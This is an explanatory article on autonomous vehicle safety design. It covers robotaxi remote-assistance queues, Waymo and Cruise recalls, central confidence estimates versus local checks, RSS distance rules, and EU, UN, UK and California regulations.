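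A power cut lowers every car's confidence for the same reason. Suppose each moving car now reaches a dark signal every two minutes and requests help at one in five of them. The fleet of 800 cars initially generates 80 requests a minute, more than the 60 that can be answered, so a queue builds up. Cars waiting for an answer make no new requests, so the queue stops growing once only 600 cars are still moving, because they generate 60 requests a minute. The other 200 are stopped at any given moment, and each stop lasts an average of 3 minutes and 20 seconds.

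In general, with $N$ cars, $c$ staff, $s$ minutes per answer and $r$ requests per minute from each moving car, an overloaded service settles at about

$$Q = N - \frac{c}{rs}$$

stopped cars, and each stop lasts about $Qs/c$ minutes. In the example, $r$ is 0.1 and $s$ is 0.5.

| Staff | Dark signals that prompt a request | Seconds per answer | Cars stopped at any moment | Average stop (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
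| 30 | 20% | 30 | 200 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 20% | 45 | 400 | 10 |
| 30 | 30% | 30 | 400 | 6.7 |
| 30 | 10% | 30 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 60 | 20% | 30 | 38 | 0.5 |

If each answer takes remote staff 50% longer, the average stop lasts three times as long. That is a realistic worry, since a jammed intersection is harder to judge from a distance than an empty one. Halving the number of requests nearly eliminates the queue. Doubling the staff does too, but more than 50 of the 60 people would have nothing to do on a normal day.

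The example leaves out how stopped cars affect one another. During the real power cut, some robotaxis blocked others, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS). Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first. If staff answer requests in the order they arrive, they may give one car permission to cross while the car in front of it is still waiting. The commentary suggests that these jams are hard to clear when remote assistance treats each car as independent.

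A confidence layer inside each car can't solve this problem alone. A car should be more willing to ask for help when an answer takes 30 seconds than when it takes ten minutes, so the right threshold for asking depends on how many other cars are asking. SIGMA, the cloud-assisted system described earlier, subtracts a penalty for the expected delay before it makes a call. A robotaxi could do the same, but only if the company sent it the current waiting time.

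### What Waymo changed after the power cut

Waymo said it was giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". This should reduce requests for help by giving the cars better evidence about why a signal looks dark. When a car detects no lit lamp, the signal may have lost power or the software may have missed the light. If the car has been told that the whole district has no electricity, a loss of power becomes much the more likely explanation.

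Waymo also said it was adjusting its confirmation rules to suit a larger fleet. That could mean using the new information better or just raising the threshold for asking for help. Either change would shorten the queue, but with a higher threshold, some cars would proceed where a person would have told them to wait. Waymo's post doesn't separate the two changes or give results for either.

The company promised to improve its emergency plans and update its training for police and fire crews, more than 25,000 of whom had already taken it. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, said the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. Both specialists, quoted in an article carried by the Cyprus Mail, favored extra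 permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size. The queueing example gives some support to that idea, because a company that adds cars without adding staff or reducing requests moves closer to the point where a doubt shared by many cars produces more requests than its staff can handle.

### Driving into floodwater

Waymo's cars waited too much in San Francisco, but in 2026 the company recalled its software several times because cars had kept going when they should have stopped.

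On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that the car might not be able to cross, but the car only slowed down and drove on. Waymo reported this in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. The report describes the defect as a tendency to "slow but not stop" for a possibly impassable flooded lane on faster roads.

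Here the car already had a relevant warning and slowed down, but slowing was the wrong response. A confidence layer that merged this warning with others would have produced the same result if it had also only slowed the car, though it might have prevented that result by stopping the car. Slowing makes sense when a pedestrian is half hidden, because it gives both the pedestrian and the car more time to react. It helps much less if the water is too deep at any speed. The right fallback depended on the cause of the doubt, which a single merged number leaves out.

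The filing leaves the field for the cause blank, so it isn't clear why the car kept going. One possibility is that the software treated a stop on a 40 mph road as dangerous in itself. On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain by changing its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. This first remedy did not change how the software chose between stopping and continuing, and Waymo was still working on a permanent repair. In May it also paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

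### Closed freeway lanes

In Phoenix, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned freeway construction zones once on April 11 and five times on April 19. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered freeway lanes with active construction. One passenger told CBS News that the car sped up despite construction signs, lights and police in the distance.

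In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said its software may have failed to recognize the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A confidence signal might help with the first problem if the software was unsure about the cones and signs, but not if it confidently read the closed lane as open. The second problem concerns how the planner ranks hazards, which better uncertainty estimates wouldn't necessarily change.

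Waymo's remedy covered 3,871 vehicles and reached every driverless car by June 29. It improved recognition of construction zones and raised their priority. It also made the car slow down when the software detects that it "may be in a construction zone". Slowing down this way is close to a confidence gate, since the car acts before it is certain. But it responds to only one kind of uncertainty and doesn't require a combined signal from perception, prediction and planning. Waymo also made more remote assistance available for cars that enter a freeway construction zone.

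Remote assistance is harder to use at freeway speeds, as Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of *The Verge*, said in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026). At 70 mph a car covers 31 meters a second, so it would travel about 156 meters while waiting five seconds for an answer. At 25 mph it would travel 56 meters in the same time. On a freeway the car therefore has to slow down or choose a lane before anyone can advise it, and a request for help can't replace a good onboard response.

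### The California restriction and the November recall

The June remedy did not end the problem. Waymo's cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On November 6, Waymo narrowed the cars' permitted routes to reduce this risk, as Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* noted, but three more incidents followed on November 9 (Rivers, 2026). The company reported no collisions or injuries.

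Two incidents led California to act. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state, for both testing and passenger rides. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said the incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrections made after May. Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides in its other markets the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). It continued freeway tests with trained specialists behind the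 wheel.

Waymo filed a new recall on November 19 covering 4,488 vehicles. At the end of the month it was still developing a permanent remedy, and for now its cars stay off freeways. California will lift its restriction only after Waymo shows that its corrections work.

The rule for possible construction zones may have failed to prevent these incidents because the software didn't suspect a closure, or because it suspected one and responded too weakly. Hawkins described one car that rolled through a construction site without braking. If that is accurate, the first explanation is more likely for that car. Koopman has suggested a deeper cause, Waymo's move to end-to-end AI. According to Clubic, he told *The Verge* that Waymo has stumbled over details such as a gap between two cones since the move. Such a network can misread a familiar object in an unfamiliar setting, and may do so with high confidence.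 However, Koopman is judging from outside the company, and Waymo's filing on the earlier construction-zone recall doesn't mention such a change.

The robotaxis are also hard to compare with human drivers. The eleven incidents took place over 40 days, but they don't give an error rate without the number of freeway miles the cars drove or the number of closures they handled correctly.

### Cars that stopped and then set off too soon

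A second recall, filed on the same day in November, concerns a collision on May 8, 2026, at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. An officer signaled a Waymo car to stop, and it did, at the stop line according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. Passing traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* gives this sequence, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms that the officer was temporarily hidden before the collision.

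This is one of the better cases for a confidence signal. When the officer disappeared from view, the car had less information about whether it could go, and a signal that showed lower confidence whenever something blocked an important view could have kept it at the line. Waymo could also have fixed the problem more narrowly, with a rule that an order to stop stays in force until someone cancels it. The problem resembles the one in the Tempe crash, where the software discarded earlier information about the pedestrian. Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6, but the published accounts don't describe what the update changed.

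Waymo's cars had a similar problem with school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus with flashing red lights sometimes drove on before the lights went off or the stop arm folded back. The recall covered about 3,000 vehicles. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall's software update had failed, because most of the violations it was examining had occurred after Waymo said the update was in place.

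In these cases the car had detected the bus and begun the right maneuver, so the main problem was probably the rule for resuming, not doubt about the bus. A gate with an excellent threshold for stopping can still be dangerous if it lets the car go as soon as the road ahead looks clear. For a school bus, the car should wait until the lights are off and the stop arm is in. Traffic law sets that condition, and a general confidence score doesn't include it.

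### When pulling over causes the harm

The most serious case of a harmful fallback involved Cruise, a robotaxi company then owned by General Motors. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, but it hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 meters). California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company eventually shut down.

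Pulling over is often the right way to reach a minimal risk condition, because a car at the curb is less likely to be hit than one in a traffic lane. Here the car had already stopped, but it moved again to reach a position its designers considered safer. Cruise recalled its software the following month because, after some crashes, the software could make a car pull over when staying still was better.

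A confidence layer might have prevented the dragging if it had covered doubt about what the car had struck and kept the car still when that doubt arose. If it had only rejected the normal plan and triggered the standard fallback, the car would still have pulled over. The car would also have needed some sign that it had misread the crash, which it doesn't have when it confidently misclassifies one. An independent check for a person under or beside the car, before it moves after a collision, would address the danger more directly.

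## Is one central estimate safer than several local checks?

Engineers could protect a car with a dozen local checks, each of which detects one danger and can intervene by itself. For example, one could detect a person under a stopped car, and another could use radar to brake for a close obstacle. Neither requires a measure of the prediction or planning software's confidence. Alternatively, engineers could build a central estimate that combines evidence from the whole system and controls whether the plan goes ahead. Most of the arguments on both sides are about design principles, and the few measurements rarely compare the two arrangements directly.

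### The case for a central estimate

Many errors show up only when a second system or a person disagrees. A perception system that has missed a motorcycle reports an empty lane, and nothing in that report looks wrong. In *The Safety Shell*, Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues (2023) call such failures functional insufficiencies, meaning limits in a function that certain circumstances expose. They cite an analysis of test drives that attributed 69 percent of disengagements to insufficiencies and only 14 percent to faults. During a test drive, a human notices the problem. Without that person, they argue, the car needs at least two different driving systems and a way to compare them.

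Comparing two systems' outputs can show that they disagree, but not which one is wrong. If the camera software reports a clear lane and the lidar software reports an obstacle, the central component still has to choose which report to use. Many disagreements are harmless, such as slightly different outlines around the same truck. Hanselaar and colleagues warn that a car that switches to its fallback at every disagreement will often stop unnecessarily.

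A central estimate could also catch plans that pass every local check. A car that stays safely in its lane past the only exit it can use has broken no distance rule, but it can't finish its trip. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested similar faults by corrupting high-level commands in a highway simulator. Conventional safety checks on the vehicle did not detect the faults. A monitor that predicted each command's outcome, and rejected commands that would make the car unsafe or its mission impossible, raised the success rate. These measurements support looking beyond the next few seconds, but they are weaker support for a confidence layer, because predicting a command's outcome is different from merging confidence scores.

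The last argument is about responsibility: if one part decides when to stop, engineers know which part to examine after a crash. The robotaxi company Zoox has a "robot monitor" intended to keep an overall assessment of the vehicle's health across hardware and software, according to *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026). Before the Tempe crash, Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency braking partly because the brakes could not rank competing commands, which shows why a system needs a way to settle conflicts. However, an arbiter that ranks commands can be very simple and doesn't have to estimate anything itself.

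*A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* argues that safety depends on passing uncertainty through the whole system, not on local confidence scores. But it also calls for monitoring at every boundary between modules, so its system-wide view doesn't rule out local checks.

### The case for local checks

Local checks can be faster than a central estimate. A radar check can request braking as soon as the radar has tracked an obstacle, whereas a central estimate that includes the planner's uncertainty isn't complete until the planner has run. A central layer could avoid the wait by using the latest value from each component, but it would then be mixing estimates from different moments. How much time local checks save therefore depends on the design of the central layer.

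Local checks can also keep a fault from spreading. If the lidar software starts producing nonsense, a car with local checks loses one of them, but in a car with a merged score, the bad output affects the number that controls the whole car. However, a local check with authority over the brakes can also stop the car by mistake, and a car with twelve such checks has twelve sources of false alarms. A check can instead trigger a milder response, such as the switch to a simpler perception system in *Connected Dependability Cage*.

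Local checks also have an advantage when software is updated. Retraining a perception network may shift its confidence scores, so a threshold set on the merged score may no longer mean the same thing. Salvi and colleagues built a monitor that learns human-readable rules for which conditions, such as weather, time of day and image contrast, tend to produce perception errors. Engineers can continue training it after they retrain the network. On recorded driving data, the monitor improved safety more than other monitors did while keeping the system available, but Salvi and colleagues did not compare it with a central layer. Engineers still have to test the whole car after retraining, because a new perception network also changes the input to prediction and planning.

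If every safeguard passes through one layer, a software crash in that layer disables them all. Separate hardware can reduce this risk. The sensor survey describes cars that keep the integrity monitor and the fallback controller on a lockstep microcontroller, a chip whose processors run the same instructions and compare results. The fallback can then continue even if the main perception computer stalls. Local checks don't entirely remove the risk of a shared failure, because they use the same brakes and usually need an arbiter. The two designs differ in how complicated the shared part is.

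### Separating the monitor from the driver

Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, recommend a monitor/actuator pair, in which a simple function (the "monitor") checks the more complex software that drives the car (the "actuator"). They thought the complex algorithms would be very hard to certify, but that engineers could arrange the system so that existing software safety methods would work. The monitor has to meet the strict standard, and the software it checks can then occasionally be wrong without causing a crash.

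A merged confidence layer fits this principle badly. Its inputs come from the networks it is supposed to supervise, and if it uses another trained network to merge them, engineers face the same certification problem again.

Even a simple monitor is limited by its view of the road. Hanselaar and colleagues compare several versions of the design, whose strengths and weaknesses they derive mainly by reasoning about each architecture:

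| How the design judges or limits the plan | What it can catch | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Main system's own picture of the scene | Planning errors | It can't detect perception errors |
| A separate, simpler picture | Planning errors, and perception errors that the second picture does not share | A phantom object in the second picture can trigger the fallback |
| A separate picture, plus a comparison of the two | Some perception errors before they become dangerous | Harmless differences can trigger the fallback |
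| Planner uses only space that both pictures show as free | Obstacles that one picture misses | The car drives more cautiously |
| The main picture and two separate ones | More perception errors | More chances of a false alarm |

### When the monitor reads the planner's own features

If a network does not detect a motorcycle, its internal features may contain no trace of it. In that case, a confidence layer that uses those features will evaluate the plan as if the lane were empty, just as the planner did. RiskMonitor-G had this problem with objects that UniAD had not detected.

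Designers accept the risk because a planner's internal features might reveal uncertainty that the final plan doesn't show. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested whether they do in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*. They trained small networks to predict failures of the planner VAD on nuScenes recordings. One version received the planner's internal features, another received only the car's own motion, the route command (such as "turn left") and the planned path, and a third received all of these.

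| Failure to predict | Ranking score: internal features | Ranking score: motion, command and path | Ranking score: everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path averages over 2 meters from the human's | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Final heading differs from the human's by over 10 degrees | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Path touches a road boundary when the human's does not | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| Path comes within 1 meter of a road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | Not reported |

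Adding internal features never produced a statistically clear improvement. The monitor that receives the planned path has an obvious advantage on the first two failures, because they are defined partly by that path. The boundary test is fairer because this monitor doesn't receive the road map, and the monitor still did at least as well as the others on that test.

The last row matters most for collisions, and neither monitor did well on it. The planned path comes from the same network as the internal features, so switching from one to the other gives the monitor no new evidence about the road. Advani and colleagues did not compare either monitor with an independent sensor, a comparison that would have measured the shared blind spot directly.

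The heading scores are also less useful than they look. The route command alone scored 0.795, because heading failures are more common in turns. Among sharply curved paths, where most of these failures occur, every monitor performed close to chance. A gate that used this signal would mostly slow the car in turns. These results come from small monitors in an open-loop test, so a more elaborate monitor might get more information from the features.

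### Distance rules that need no confidence score

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a mathematical version of the local approach. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They note that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash, because a car surrounded by others on a highway can't stop them from hitting it. RSS therefore aims to ensure that the automated car never causes a crash. It turns five rules of careful driving into formulas: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on the right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

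For a car following another in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left[0,\ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to $a$ during that time and must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder. The rule assumes that the front car never brakes harder than $b_{\max}$.

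Suppose both cars travel at 15 meters per second, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, $a=2$, $b_{\min}=4$ and $b_{\max}=8$ meters per second squared. The safe gap is about 26 meters. If the actual gap falls below that, the rear car must start braking within half a second and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that follows this rule will not hit the one ahead, as long as the front car brakes no harder than $b_{\max}$ and does not reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to confirm that no collisions occur along the direction of travel, and extended the proof to compiled code.

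RSS also avoids the merging problem, because each nearby road user places its own limit on the car's acceleration and the car obeys the strictest. The parameters determine how cautious the car is. If $b_{\max}$ is infinite, the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and the gap in the example grows to 40 meters. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to help set the values, which could change on wet or icy roads.

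All of this depends on correct positions and speeds. In the example, suppose the gap is 30 meters and the perception system estimates the front car's speed as 15 meters per second when it is really 10. RSS accepts the gap because it calculates a safe gap of 26 meters from the wrong speed, but the true safe gap is 33.5 meters. In the Mobileye paper's own example, a car is traveling at 30 meters per second toward a stationary vehicle 150 meters away. A sideways error of 5 meters, about 3 percent of the distance, can make a vehicle blocking the lane appear to be parked beside the road. The software then doesn't brake, although the car should be braking at 3 meters per second squared.

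Mobileye's answer is to use three sensing subsystems, each based on different technology, and let the majority decide whether the situation is dangerous. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most $p$, and two miss it together at most $c$ times as often as independence implies, then

$$\Pr(\text{majority misses the danger}) \le 3cp^2$$

The same bound applies to false reports of danger, so the limit for both errors together is $6cp^2$. With $p$ at one in 100,000 per hour and $c=1$, that is 0.6 errors per billion hours, within Mobileye's target of one. With $c=10$, it is six. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that $c$ should stay small because bad weather makes cameras miss objects but makes lidar report objects that aren't there. This physical argument is plausible, but $c$ would still have to be measured, which would require enough driving to observe joint failures. The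 method was meant to avoid collecting that huge amount of data.

### Three checks in a production car

BMW built a system of this type for sale, Personal Pilot L3, which drives in highway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometers per hour (37 mph) and lets the person in the driver's seat look away from the road. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety work behind it.

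In their simplified account, radar, camera and lidar each have a separate channel that tracks objects and checks a speed-dependent safety distance. If at least two channels request emergency braking, the car brakes. A fourth channel, the "comfort channel", handles ordinary driving. The arbiter lets the emergency system act only when the comfort channel has not responded enough, so safety does not depend on that channel. In the production version, the comfort channel fuses data from all the sensors. If the car violates the safety limits of two or more separate channels, it switches to a safe fallback path.

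BMW centralizes the decision but not the uncertainty, since each local channel contributes a yes or no to the central voter and arbiter. Werling and colleagues assume in their example that the voter and arbiter work as specified because they are so simple. This is a good reply to the worry about a single point of failure, but it could not be used so easily to defend a design with a merged score and a learned rule.

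An example with invented numbers shows why separate channels appeal to people who must prove a car safe. In 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Allowing for the small sample, Werling and colleagues estimate miss rates of about 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 percent. If the misses are independent, at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian in only 0.0011 percent of encounters. Testing the whole car would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate. But if the misses overlapped as much as the individual rates allow, at least two sensors would miss the same pedestrian in 0.3 percent of encounters, about 270 times as often. Werling and colleagues call independence the assumption of a first analysis, and their full method includes a study of dependent failures.

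Voting also discards information. If all three channels place an obstacle just beyond the safety distance, none requests braking, even though a small error in each could mean the car is already too close. A central estimate could respond to the three close readings together. BMW's safety margins reduce the problem, but they apply in every situation, including when all three sensors are accurate.

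### Comparing every plan with every picture

Hanselaar and colleagues put more of the work in the center. Their Safety Shell runs several complete driving systems side by side, each with its own picture of the scene and its own plan. An arbiter tests every plan against every picture. For the plan from system $j$ and the picture from system $i$, the risk at a given future moment is

$$R_{ij} = \sum_E P_{E,ij}\,S_{E,ij}$$

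where $P$ is the probability of a bad event $E$, such as a collision or leaving the lane, and $S$ is its severity. A plan counts as dangerous if its risk is too high in any of the pictures. The arbiter then follows three rules:

1. Use the preferred system if its plan is safe and the car has not switched too recently.
2. If the current plan leads toward danger, switch to another system with a safe and sufficiently preferred plan. If the danger is still some way off, the current system may first get time to correct itself.
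3. If no plan is safe and time is running out, use an emergency path.

Because one picture is enough to reject a plan, this arrangement misses fewer hazards than a majority vote but raises more false alarms. Suppose three independent systems each miss 1 percent of hazards and each report a false danger 1 percent of the time. If any one of them can reject a plan, all three miss a hazard 0.0001 percent of the time, but about 3 percent of safe plans are rejected. With a two-out-of-three vote, both rates are about 0.03 percent.

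The Safety Shell can tolerate more alarms because its usual response is milder. If one system detects an object that isn't there, the car may be able to change lanes or let another system drive instead of stopping. In numerical simulations, the Safety Shell was at least as safe as the alternative architectures and kept automated driving available more of the time. These results favor a central arbiter, though the team tested its own design and did not use a road car. The arbiter scores the risk of particular plans, so the results don't show that a general confidence score would do as well. A manufacturer would also have to pay for several complete driving systems.

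### A contract that limits bad calibration

Deglurkar and colleagues propose a compromise. Each module keeps its own uncertainty estimate, but engineers use a safety limit for the whole system to decide how often that estimate is allowed to be badly calibrated. They borrow the idea of a contract from systems engineering, in which the downstream module is guaranteed to perform to a certain level provided the upstream module meets a certain standard.

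Let $\ell$ be the upstream module's calibration error, sorted into ranges $\ell_1, \ell_2$ and so on. Let failure mean that the cost of the system's final action exceeds a chosen limit, and let $\alpha$ be the highest acceptable probability of failure. The contract is

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_k \Pr(\text{failure} \mid \ell=\ell_k)\,\Pr(\ell=\ell_k) < \alpha$$

Engineers estimate the first factor in each term from data on the downstream modules. The contract then restricts the second factor, which describes how often each level of calibration error occurs.

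Suppose a planner fails 0.1 percent of the time when perception is well calibrated and 5 percent of the time when it is badly calibrated, and the system limit is 0.2 percent. If $q$ is the share of cases with bad calibration, then

$$0.001(1-q) + 0.05q < 0.002$$

so $q$ must be below about 2 percent. If a better planner fails only 1 percent of the time under bad calibration, perception may be badly calibrated in up to 11 percent of cases. And if the planner fails 0.3 percent of the time even with good calibration, no improvement in calibration alone will meet the limit.

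Deglurkar and colleagues applied this analysis to a Boeing system that warns pilots about vehicles on a runway. A camera-based detector gave each vehicle a confidence score, and three trackers used the scores to estimate whether the vehicle really existed. The simplest tracker took each score at face value. The other two used the average and spread of recent scores, together with models or histograms based on past data, and coped better with a badly calibrated detector. This is evidence that a component can compensate for some of the faults in the uncertainty estimates it receives.

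The contract helps with updates because engineers can check a retrained detector's calibration errors against the old limit. But that works only if the planner still fails at the same rate for each level of calibration error. Two detectors can have identical calibration errors while one is overconfident about distant trucks and the other about children near the curb. The contract is also a limit for designers to meet, and it can't stop a car in traffic, because measuring calibration error requires true answers that aren't available there.

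### What changes with an end-to-end planner

An end-to-end planner removes many of the boundaries where engineers would put local checks or calibration contracts. Designers can add outputs for detected objects and predicted paths, as VAD and UniAD do, and a disagreement between these outputs may reveal a problem. But the same training shapes all of them, so their agreement is weaker evidence of safety than agreement between two systems that different teams built with different sensors.

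With a single network, a central estimate becomes easier to build, because the network already contains all the information and can output a confidence score with its plan. But the estimate loses much of its original purpose, because it can no longer compare independent components, and a low score gives little indication of whether the problem is in perception, prediction or planning. Engineers could still write a contract for the network's overall confidence, but it would limit the errors without helping them find the cause.

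Switching to an end-to-end planner affects external checks much less. BMW's voting channels do not depend on how the comfort channel works, so in principle they could supervise an end-to-end planner, and RSS can check its path if another system supplies the positions and speeds of nearby road users. The results from Advani and colleagues also suggest that a monitor of the planner's output works almost as well without access to the network's interior. A company could then replace the network without redesigning the monitor's inputs, but would have to retest the monitor on the new planner's mistakes. The car would also need a second perception system, with its own sensors or at least its own software, though its designers may have chosen end-to-end training partly to avoid maintaining separate components.

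## Do safety standards and regulations require a confidence layer?

The European Union's rules for driverless vehicles do not require a confidence layer. California's summary of its rules doesn't mention one, and neither do the published accounts of a United Nations regulation expected to take effect in early 2027. The EU rules do require a car to detect when it has reached its limits and then come to a safe stop, but a company could meet that requirement with a confidence layer, several local checks or a better planner.

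### What the engineering standards cover

Safety standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* summarizes the scope of the ISO standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failed chip. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, as when a working camera misses a pedestrian against low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both to the less predictable errors of machine learning. UL 4600 covers vehicles that drive without human supervision and requires the manufacturer to present a safety case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe.

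ISO 21448 is the standard most relevant to uncertainty because it covers hazards that occur without a fault, which a car's fault detection would miss. A confidence signal could reveal some of these hazards on the road, but only if confidence drops when they occur.

According to the survey, the standards together call for safety arguments backed by scenario tests and integrity monitoring, which means checking whether the sensors and software can still be trusted. The survey concludes that a car needs, among other things, a fallback that starts when confidence drops below a threshold. This is very close to a gate, but the survey presents it as a way to satisfy the standards, not as something they require. UL 4600 lets the manufacturer choose the technology but requires it to defend that choice.

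### When EU law makes a car stop

Under the European Commission's 2022 regulation, which is in force and was last amended in March 2026, a driverless vehicle brings itself to a minimal risk condition for two main reasons. Either it reaches the edge of its operational design domain, or a failure prevents it from driving. The vehicle has to recognize conditions such as rain, fog, light levels and lane markings, and anticipate when it is about to leave the domain.

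The car must also "evaluate its ability to fulfil" the entire driving task. This is the closest the regulation comes to requiring a measure of confidence. But the phrase appears under failures, which the regulation defines as the result of a fault. A network that gives an object a 55 percent chance of being a cyclist and a 45 percent chance of being a pedestrian is working normally, so this kind of low confidence does not by itself oblige the car to stop.

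The manufacturer still has to show that such doubt creates no unreasonable risk, because the regulation's definition of operational safety includes missed and false detections. The regulation doesn't prescribe a particular response, but its examples include slowing down, stopping, avoiding a collision and getting remote help.

Several details would affect how a company designed a gate:

- During a stop that leads to a minimal risk condition, the car should normally brake no harder than 4 meters per second squared. From 15 meters per second, that takes 28 meters, compared with 16 meters at the 7 meters per second squared used in earlier examples. A gate that relies on this kind of stop has to act sooner. (Emergency braking to avoid a collision is a separate requirement.)
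- The car may leave the stopped state only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause is gone. It must also record when it begins such a stop or asks for remote help, with the reason where appropriate. A layer that kept only the merged number $u$ would make both tasks difficult.
- A remote operator may confirm a maneuver that the car proposes while it is standing still, but may not drive the car. This resembles Waymo's confirmation checks at dark traffic signals.

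The company's application for approval has to include an outline of the software architecture, the fallback strategy and the conditions that trigger a request for remote help, but the authority doesn't prescribe the design.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which added rules for automated valet parking, lets a car continue after a brief positioning error. If the error makes the car appear to have left its permitted area, and the car then confirms that it is still inside, it does not have to go to a minimal risk condition. A gate that ended the trip whenever confidence briefly dropped would be stricter than this rule requires.

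### The United Nations regulation

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. The rules exist in two versions because countries belong to two agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle made in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

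The 1958 version, UN Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in December 2026. A depositary notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gave member countries six months to object, so the objection period ends in late January 2027. More than a fifth of them would have to object to block the regulation.

The other version, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, doesn't bind drivers or manufacturers directly. Each member of the 1998 agreement, including the United States, is expected to start its own process for adopting it. A country that decides it can't adopt it has to give written notice and a reason, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

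A manufacturer must present a safety case, with claims, arguments and evidence, to show that the system meets outcome-focused requirements, according to Connected Automated Driving's account of the draft, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. It must also keep monitoring its vehicles after they go on sale. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the texts rely more on these tools than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of automated vehicle safety, calls the regulation "technology neutral", which would be hard to reconcile with a compulsory confidence layer.

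The next round of work may come closer to addressing architecture. In October 2026 Japan proposed examining whether end-to-end systems need separate requirements, because their decisions are hard to trace and the causes of their crashes are hard to find. The United Kingdom suggested considering rules for what a car should do when it expects remote support and none arrives, as happened to some Waymo cars in San Francisco. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarizes both papers, and neither proposal had become a requirement.

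### Britain, California and the United States

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also sets a required outcome. An authorized vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally, and the principles used to judge safety must be designed to make such vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government planned to implement the full system in the second half of 2027.

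California approved new rules on April 28, 2026, some effective immediately and others being phased in. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must submit a safety case and complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy ordinary-sized vehicles. It must also report system failures, hard braking and immobilized vehicles. Reports of hard braking and immobilized vehicles would help reveal a gate that intervenes too often.

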